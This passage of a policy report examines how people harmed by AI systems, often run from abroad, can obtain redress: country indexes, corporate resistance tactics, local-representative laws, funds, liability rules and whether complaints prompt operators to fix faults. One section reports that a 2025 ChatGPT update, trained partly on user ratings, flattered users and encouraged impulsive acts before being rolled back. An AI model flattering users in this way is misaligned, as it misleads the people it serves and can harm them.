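Adams and colleagues assessed 135 countries for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country answered a questionnaire using public evidence, and a second team checked the answers. For redress, they looked for a "framework", which could be a binding law or just a strategy or guideline, and for government action, such as a programme or an oversight body. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of countries:

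| Region | Countries assessed | With a redress framework | With government action on redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 13 | 5 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Europe | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Middle East | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 58 (43%) | 33 (24%) |

Europe's lead comes largely from EU laws, which the researchers counted for each member state they assessed. Across all the topics in the index, 78 per cent of the frameworks they found in developing countries were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in developed countries. Only 28 or 29 countries had an independent oversight body (the index gives both figures).

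The index measures what governments have put in place. It does not assess companies or measure whether anyone obtained a remedy. Norway ranks first overall and Ireland third, yet Holmen's complaint, which went from Norway to Ireland, is still undecided. A country could also have a good redress law that works only against companies with an office there. The table therefore probably makes redress against foreign operators look more available than it is.

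### How companies resist claims

Pi and colleagues found six ways in which companies and public bodies resisted the people challenging them:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada said its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after it misled a customer about fares.
- They denied the harm or played it down. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot.
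- They tried to stop people from bringing a challenge at all, for example by arguing that a law did not apply to them. Clearview said Illinois's biometric law did not cover it because it was in New York.
- They defended the system as accurate or efficient, or blamed the people operating it.
- They kept evidence secret. The state of Idaho called the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.
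- They made small concessions and delayed the rest. Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime.

Meta's forum clause and its objections to Kenyan jurisdiction belong to the third group. Such arguments can help a company even when they fail, because the claimant has to pay someone to answer them.

The people who challenged Idaho's secret formula argued that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts, so they did not have to prove that the calculation was wrong. This approach suits a claimant who cannot afford a technical expert, but it is easier to use against a government than against a private company, which may owe her no explanation. Even so, Idaho had not fully carried out a 2017 settlement by 2026.

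The study relied on disputes that reached the news, a court or a regulator. It left out people who gave up after a company ignored their first email, so it cannot show how often resistance succeeds.

### A compulsory local representative

*From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) argues that technology companies use their lack of a legal presence in some countries to escape accountability. One answer is to require a foreign operator to appoint a representative in each country it serves. This would cost a large company little, since it could hire a local firm instead of opening an office.

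South Korea's AI Basic Act has required this since 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the rule can apply to a foreign AI company with no address or office in the country if it had any of the following in the previous year:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million)
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million)
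- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct something.

South Korea's AI Act requires OpenAI and Google to appoint local representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. An anonymous "nudifier" site would probably fall below the thresholds for this requirement, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes them for shielding all but the largest foreign companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, recommends basing stricter oversight on whether a system is "high impact", regardless of the company's size or location. That would be fairer to large companies and could cover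 a small foreign hiring tool, but it might still miss an image generator.

The penalties are weak. The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is generally not imposing fines during the law's first year, except in cases of serious harm.

The EU's AI Act has similar rules in Articles 22 and 54, as Kim (2026) notes. Article 54, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, has applied since August 2025.

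A representative does not necessarily help someone who wants to sue. South Korea's separate data-protection law also requires some foreign companies to appoint an agent and publish the agent's name, address, telephone number and email. The duties reproduced in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents* cover privacy management, reporting data breaches and giving documents to the authorities, but not accepting a claimant's court papers or paying a judgment. A law meant to provide redress would need to add both duties, and perhaps require a deposit.

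The main danger for a small country is that the operator leaves. Park (2026) explains in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* that South Korea had unusual bargaining power. Naver, a Korean company, had an estimated 63 per cent of the country's search market in 2025, and Google had 30 per cent. The survival of such domestic companies helped South Korea choose its own approach to regulation. Even so, the government took American companies' views and possible trade disputes into account.

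If foreign operators left Malawi to avoid appointing a local representative, the country would have no large domestic provider like South Korea's Naver to replace them. Malawi could exempt small operators, but then the people they harm would have no representative to contact. It may be better for neighbouring countries to share one representative, as EU members do, because an operator would then have to leave the whole region to avoid the duty.

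### Legal aid and litigation funds

A public fund could pay for lawyers, translators and technical experts, and cover the other side's costs if the claimant lost. It would help most in countries such as Kenya and India, where lawyers cannot charge fees that depend on winning. Governments could finance it from fines. For example, 1 per cent of Nigeria's $220 million penalty against Meta would provide $2.2 million.

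Spending the fund's money on years of argument about jurisdiction is hard to justify when many people in the same country have no lawyer for an eviction or a criminal trial. The fund might also win a judgment that nobody could collect. It would therefore do better to support a few cases that could help many people, which means refusing most individual claimants. It should also be independent of the government, since some claims will concern systems the government uses.

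Shared tools cost much less. Pi and colleagues recommend complaint templates, reporting platforms and collections of documented harms that later claimants can reuse. A template could help someone complain to a regulator without a lawyer, but it will not win a contested lawsuit.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Claimants normally have to prove that the operator was at fault and caused their injury, using records that the operator holds. The law could instead presume fault, causation or both once a claimant shows that her account is plausible, and require the operator to disprove what is presumed. The family of a patient who received treatment too late could then make the software companies explain what their update had changed.

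The EU has adopted a limited version in its revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not an unfair refusal of credit.

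This would cost a government little, because companies and their insurers would bear most of the expense. But if nobody can reconstruct what a model did, a company might have to pay for harm it did not cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a related problem with strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not at fault. Small firms that build products on other companies' models, particularly in poorer countries, may be unable to bear the risk. If insurance became too expensive, some would withdraw their products from small markets. A legislator could reduce this danger by applying the presumption only to the company that controls the relevant records.

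A presumption also does nothing for a claimant whose case ends before anyone considers the evidence, as the Rohingya refugees' case did.

Venturini and Meira propose a permanent international mechanism for documenting AI harms, which would strengthen and connect existing organisations and UN human rights bodies. It could help a rejected applicant show that others had the same experience, but it could not force an operator to open its records.

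### International compensation schemes

A compensation fund would avoid most of these disputes by paying people without having to establish who was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes two precedents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines, including in war zones and countries with weak courts. For nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention makes the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and provides three layers of money: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

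AI companies could pay for a similar fund through a levy. ChatGPT had an estimated one billion weekly users in early 2026, according to Adams and colleagues, so a levy of ten cents per user per year would raise $100 million annually. The Ethiopian petitioners alone are asking for about $2.4 billion, so the fund would have to limit payments. It would also need a definition of an AI injury that a claims officer could apply without a long investigation. That may be feasible for a sexual deepfake but very hard for a recommender system's part in a killing.

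If governments paid instead, taxpayers would cover the losses while AI companies kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds far less support among scholars for fully state-funded schemes than for no-fault compensation in general. Governments wanted vaccines and nuclear power for public reasons, and the case for subsidising a commercial chatbot is weaker.

A levy avoids that problem, but anonymous operators would not pay it, so OpenAI's customers would end up compensating people harmed by a "nudifier" in Minsk. If the levy depended on the number of users in each country, some companies might leave countries where they earn almost nothing. A levy on worldwide revenue would remove that incentive, but the countries where the largest AI companies are based would have to agree to collect it.

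## Whether redress changes how deployed systems behave

A compensation fund could pay everyone harmed by a faulty AI system without the fault being fixed. Redress can lead an operator to correct its system because complaints and lawsuits give the operator information about what went wrong, and payments, fines and legal fees make the fault more expensive to keep.

Complaints lead an operator to repair a fault it didn't know about only if harmed people notice the harm and report it, somebody recognises that separate reports describe the same fault, and the operator wants to repair it. The prospect of paying for harm leads to a repair only if the operator expects the harm to cost it more than the repair would. If an operator already knows about a fault and profits from it, another complaint adds little information, so only the cost is likely to persuade it to repair the fault.

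### How uneven reporting hides a fault

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that harms 1,000 people in each of two countries. In the first country 10 per cent of them report it, and in the second 0.5 per cent do, so the operator receives 100 reports from the first and 5 from the second. If its engineers investigate a problem only after 20 reports from the same country, they will repair the fault in the first country but not investigate it in the second, where it would have to harm 4,000 people to produce 20 reports.

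The difference matters less if one flaw in the model causes the harm in both countries, because a single repair could help everyone. It matters a great deal if the chatbot makes different mistakes in different languages, because engineers may correct its medical advice in English without fixing the errors in Hausa.

These percentages are invented, but real reporting rates can be very low even among professionals. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied software that writes up doctors' appointments at a large American hospital system. The 470 doctors could comment on each note inside the app, but did so for only 467 of 50,123 appointments, or less than 1 per cent. One doctor sent 151 comments and 415 sent none. Nobody knows how many notes contained errors, and some doctors may have corrected mistakes without reporting them. Comments about sleep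 medicine formed a large group, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often. An engineer who counted comments might have concluded that the software was unusually bad at sleep medicine.

Reporting also varies with wealth and education. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured how quickly New Yorkers tell the city about problems with street trees. The city doesn't know when a branch fell, so they measured how often people reported a problem again after a first report had shown it existed and before the city responded. For example, if ten damaged trees wait a total of 60 days after their first reports and receive 30 more, people are reporting each tree about once every two days. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, and those with higher incomes and more graduates tended to be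 faster. A social network could use the same method, because several people often report the same post.

Medicine regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* cites research suggesting that up to 95 per cent of harmful reactions to drugs go unreported. Africa supplies less than 1 per cent of the reports in the World Health Organization's database, according to *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis*. But reporting can improve quickly. *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program* describes a rise in Tanzania from 2 reports per million people in 2018 to 85 in 2019, after a programme to encourage reporting. That was still well below the 200 per million that the WHO's monitoring centre expects. However, the low-reporting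 country in the chatbot example would need only a fourfold rise to reach 20 reports.

Public databases of AI incidents do little to fill the gap. Seven contributors supplied more than 70 per cent of the entries in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and most entries concern systems made by American companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the database relies almost entirely on news reports in English. If a chatbot harms someone during a conversation in Hausa and no English-language journalist reports it, the incident is unlikely to appear there.

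### How complaints helped OpenAI find a fault

Information about a fault can lead to a very fast correction when many people see the same fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Users posted examples online. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the chatbot's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company lists user feedback among the signals it was watching.

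OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. Its evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable. People may rate bad advice highly because they enjoy it, so an operator that learns only from ratings can reinforce a harm that a complaint would have revealed.

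The conditions for a correction were unusually good because the fault affected people everywhere, it produced funny and alarming screenshots, and OpenAI could undo it by switching back to an existing model. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, compare it with Reddit posts about people who developed delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those posts did not lead to as quick a public correction, partly because the problem was more complicated. The researchers also suspect that individual stories on Reddit were less persuasive than thousands of people on X complaining about the same thing at once.

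### Pooling reports to find a pattern

Less visible faults need a more deliberate way of combining reports. Dai, Raji and their co-authors compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had resulted from these patterns. Health authorities, by contrast, search reports of vaccine side effects for any that are reported unusually often. Individual doctors noticed that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers then used pooled reports to establish that the risk was concentrated in young men.

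*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding such groups as reports arrive. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users of the product or service. After every report, software updates a score for each group and flags a group once there is strong enough evidence that it is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. The test limits the chance of ever flagging a group that isn't over-represented to that degree, even though it checks many groups repeatedly.

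A group may be over-represented in reports because its members complain more, not because they suffer more harm. The researchers therefore divide the over-representation by the largest plausible ratio of the group's reporting rate to the average. Suppose women over 65 make up 10 per cent of loan applicants but at least 17.5 per cent of reports, or 1.75 times their share. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to report a given harm, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 divided by 1.25).

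The researchers tried the test on the actual sequence of 2021 myocarditis reports, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With the factor set at two, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 in May after 241. The researchers already knew which illness to look for, which made the task easier.

They also used records of about 183,000 rejected applications at three large American mortgage lenders in 2019. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so they simulated who might report. When they looked for groups over-represented by at least 20 per cent, the same version of the test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who they assumed would complain. The groups it found had been rejected despite healthy finances about 65 to 70 per cent more often than average. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent, which leaves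 more room for differences in reporting, increased the reports needed to between roughly 4,600 and 16,400.

That is a serious problem for low-resource jurisdictions. Suppose the two countries in the chatbot example have equal numbers of users. The high-reporting country supplies 100 of the 105 reports, about 1.9 times its share of users, so with enough reports the test could flag it even though the fault harms the same number of people in each country. If the fault harmed ten times as many people in the other country, that country would still supply only a third of the reports, and the test would never flag it. Better statistics can't correct for missing complaints unless somebody separately measures how likely people are to complain.

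Whoever runs a system for reporting harm also needs influence over the AI system's operator. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from people who regretted watching videos that YouTube had recommended. It found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommender system because of the study. An outside organisation like Mozilla can publish the patterns it finds but can't fix the recommender itself. If the operator collects the reports instead, it can ignore them without anyone finding out.

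### When paying is cheaper than repairing

Suppose a fault costs 10,000 people $500 each, a total of $5 million. If 1 per cent of them make a claim, 20 per cent of the claimants win and half of the winners manage to collect, the operator pays ten people a total of $5,000. If a repair would cost $200,000, the operator saves $195,000 by not fixing the fault.

Different reforms change that result by very different amounts:

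| What changes | Operator pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 |
| Every winner collects | $10,000 |
| Every claimant wins | $25,000 |
| Every claimant wins and collects | $50,000 |
| Everyone harmed makes a claim | $500,000 |

Making it easier to claim has by far the largest effect because so few people claim now. If 40 per cent of those harmed claimed, the operator would have a financial reason to buy the repair, even if the chances of winning and collecting stayed the same. If only 1 per cent claimed, the operator would pay out just a quarter of what the repair costs, even if every claimant won and collected.

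A collective action that automatically includes everyone harmed can have a similar effect. With the same odds, the operator would face a one-in-ten chance of paying $5 million, or $500,000 on average. An opt-in action would do much less unless thousands of people joined. A law could instead increase each award. The ten people who collect would have to receive $20,000 each to make the repair worthwhile for the operator, though awards of that size would probably also attract more claimants and lawyers.

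The operator's own legal costs could matter more than the compensation. If it had to spend $1,950 answering each of the 100 claims, its total bill would reach $200,000. A free complaint that requires a proper individual answer may therefore put more pressure on an operator than a court that awards a few people small sums. Most of that pressure would disappear if the operator could reply automatically.

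The example leaves out any money the operator makes from the fault. A repair to a recommender system can cost far more than the engineers' time if people then spend less time on the service. The Ethiopian petitioners allege that Meta rejected changes to Facebook's ranking for this reason. If the $200,000 repair also reduced the operator's revenue by $2 million, the repair would not be profitable even if every harmed person brought a claim.

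Clearview has apparently not paid its European fines, so they have given it almost no financial reason to obey. Small awards have a similar weakness. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Milan court that ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. The money may have helped him, but no company of Google's size would redesign a search engine to avoid an award that small.

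### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

Xiao, Zou and their co-authors also tried to establish how often harm from an AI system leads to any response. They used 1,060 incidents submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They developed a list of ten possible responses from 200 incidents that had led to substantial action, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read the incident summaries and linked articles and record which responses had occurred.

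| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
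| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The researchers grouped these into four broader categories. They found acknowledgment in 54 per cent of incidents, steps to establish responsibility in 47 per cent, remedy in 15 per cent and reform in 28 per cent.

Those labels make the results sound better than they are. "Acknowledgment" includes public outcry and statements in which a company denied or excused the harm. "Remedy" includes fines paid to a government, which may not help the people affected. "Reform" includes taking down a single piece of content. Reforms other than such removals and recalls occurred in at most 22 per cent of incidents. The closest measure of how often systems were fixed is the 11 per cent of incidents in which someone, nearly always the company that made the system, changed its design.

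The figures also depend on how accurately the model labelled the articles. Its labels matched the researchers' own 87 per cent of the time on what had happened and 79 per cent on who had done it. Errors matter most for rare outcomes such as compensation. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3 per cent of the incidents where there was none, those errors would account for about 30 of the 65 cases.

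News coverage probably distorts the results in both directions. Companies are more likely to respond to incidents that reach the news, so the true share of harms that lead to a correction may be much lower. But journalists can miss private payments and unannounced repairs. The percentages count incidents, not people. A design change that follows a complaint may also have had another cause.

Richards and colleagues used a stricter definition of a company response and found far fewer. Of the 962 incidents they studied in the AI Incident Database, 48 had a report tagged as a response, although the editors had started tagging responses only in 2023. Most of these reports described reactions from other people or comments that journalists had obtained from companies. Only five were official responses that companies had volunteered.

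A response was no more likely when the same organisation had built and deployed the system, which made it clear whom to blame. Such cases made up 45 per cent of all the incidents, but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Police in Detroit made one of the more substantial changes, introducing more safeguards for face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The lawsuit was against an American public body in an American court, so it avoided most of the difficulties of pursuing a foreign operator.

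### Whether redress caused the changes

The cases of people harmed from abroad have produced a few corrections, but it is often unclear what caused them:

| Case | What changed | Type of change | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian petition and Rohingya lawsuit | Nothing traceable to either case | None | |
| European orders against Clearview | Nothing outside Britain, where the appeal continues | None | |
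| Indian public figure and the Oversight Board | Meta removed the image and blocked copies | Individual fix | The appeal |
| Iris scans in Kenya | The companies deleted Kenyans' data | Individual fix for everyone scanned | The court order and the regulator |
| Brian Hood and ChatGPT | ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation | Individual fix | His lawyers' letter, publicity or a newer model |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen and ChatGPT | Web search replaced the false answer | System fix | OpenAI's product development |
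| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | OpenAI added correction requests and age checks | Partial system fix | The ban |
| Grok's pictures in January 2026 | X restricted image generation | Partial system fix | Publicity and pressure from governments |
| Offlimits in Amsterdam | No confirmed change since the order | Unknown | |

Italy's ban is the best evidence that formal action changed a system, because OpenAI had to meet the regulator's conditions to get the ban lifted. In Holmen's case, OpenAI had added web search before noyb complained, so the complaint can't have caused that change.

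The effects of redress are hard to separate from those of publicity because lawsuits and investigations attract reporters. The Indian picture on Instagram is unusual because Meta removed it after the Oversight Board selected the case, although Meta knew of no news reports that it was spreading. This is good evidence that an appeal can fix an individual case without press attention, though the fix depended on the Board, which selects very few cases.

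Grok's January restrictions had several possible causes, but OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's flattery without a lawsuit or regulatory action. Publicity may therefore work faster when a fault is easy to see, but it is unreliable for ordinary people, whose problems seldom make the news.

Better records could help settle the question. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends recording whether each incident came to light through a regulator, a journalist, a platform report or a school complaint. If researchers also recorded when the operator changed its system, they could compare similar faults that surfaced in different ways.

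When a system changes only in the country that demanded it, the change is easy to attribute to that country's action but protects nobody elsewhere. A worldwide change helps far more people, but it could have had many causes.

### Responses that leave the fault in place

Pressure on an operator can also make things worse, because a repair is seldom the only way to reduce complaints and costs.

**Blocking by country.** An operator can switch off a feature where it faces legal trouble and keep offering it elsewhere, as X promised to do with Grok's pictures. Some geographic limits are reasonable because laws differ, but users in other countries can still use the feature to harm people where it is blocked. If an operator withdraws its whole service, it also loses local users' reports of faults that still affect people elsewhere.

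Making platforms pay for harmful posts can lead them to remove too much. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports, of which 300 are justified. If it has to pay for each harmful post it leaves up but nothing for each lawful post it deletes, the cheapest policy is to delete all 1,000. That would silence 700 people who had broken no rule. During a conflict, people could organise false reports against the other side to get its posts deleted. OpenAI's accidental block on the name "David Mayer" was a similar problem. Appeals against wrongful removal reduce this risk, but they also need staff who understand the language.

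**Secret settlements.** In the $5 million example, the operator could pay the ten best-prepared claimants $10,000 each in return for silence. It would spend $100,000, half the price of the repair, and each claimant would receive 20 times their loss. The other 9,990 people would not learn that a claim could succeed. Secrecy helps some claimants, especially in cases about intimate images. A court or regulator could keep their names and payments private while requiring the operator to disclose the fault and whether it has repaired it.

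An operator can reduce complaints without reducing harm by making it harder to complain. If the operator in the chatbot example hid its reporting form and the higher reporting rate fell from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent, reports would drop from 100 to 15, below its threshold for a repair. It could truthfully announce an 85 per cent fall in complaints while harming the same 1,000 people.

An operator can do this unintentionally, through an English-only reporting tool like the one the Rohingya refugees describe, or through software that closes unreviewed reports. A regulator that rewards companies for receiving few complaints would encourage more of this. It would do better to check a random sample of the system's output, or to ask a sample of users whether they were harmed and whether they reported it.

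### Complaints where audits are scarce

An audit can find harms that the affected people have no way of noticing. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of software that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Its ranking score of 0.94 out of 1 looked excellent, but at the level that triggered an alert, the software missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. A child whom the software missed would have had no reason to complain about the lack of an alert.

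The organisations that commissioned the audit never published it, so it gave the affected families no more help than an ignored complaint would have. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020 and doesn't know whether anyone adopted its recommendations.

Such audits are rare in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over a decade. Other researchers had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Eticas conducts audits, so it has an interest in promoting them, and its search could have missed some. Even if it missed half, the total would be fewer than 40.

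Auditors also need the operator's cooperation. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. A foreign company could refuse just as easily, and a small country may have little to bargain with.

Complaints cost much less than audits and can arrive every day, including after an update made since the last audit. They can also reveal problems no auditor thought to test for. But they depend on people noticing a harm and believing somebody will act, which is least likely where institutions are weak.

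A lawsuit can sometimes lead a court to order an audit of an AI system. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society organisations challenged the city's use of face recognition to find fugitives. The court ordered technical examinations, which revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the official list of fugitives, and it declared the system unconstitutional. The organisations needed only enough evidence to persuade a judge to order the examinations. A claimant in Nairobi could ask for the same kind of examination, although a company with no local assets might disobey the order.

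Regular monitoring is probably the best way to find harm that people don't report. Suppose the low-reporting country in the chatbot example has 100,000 users, each with one conversation, and the fault harms 1 per cent of them. Reviewers who checked 2,000 random conversations would expect to find about 20 examples, compared with the five that reached the operator as complaints. At five minutes per conversation, the work would take about 170 hours. The reviewers would need to know the local language, and the operator would have to protect users' privacy. If the operator refused access, a regulator or university could put typical questions to the chatbot instead.

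Countries with few complaints could also combine them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that a government setting up a reporting system has to decide which events to cover, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the results. If twenty small countries made the same choices, they could pool five reports each to get 100. Their regulators would still need staff to read the reports, and policies are not always carried out. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* found evidence of implementation in only 45 per cent of cases where developing countries had an active AI framework.
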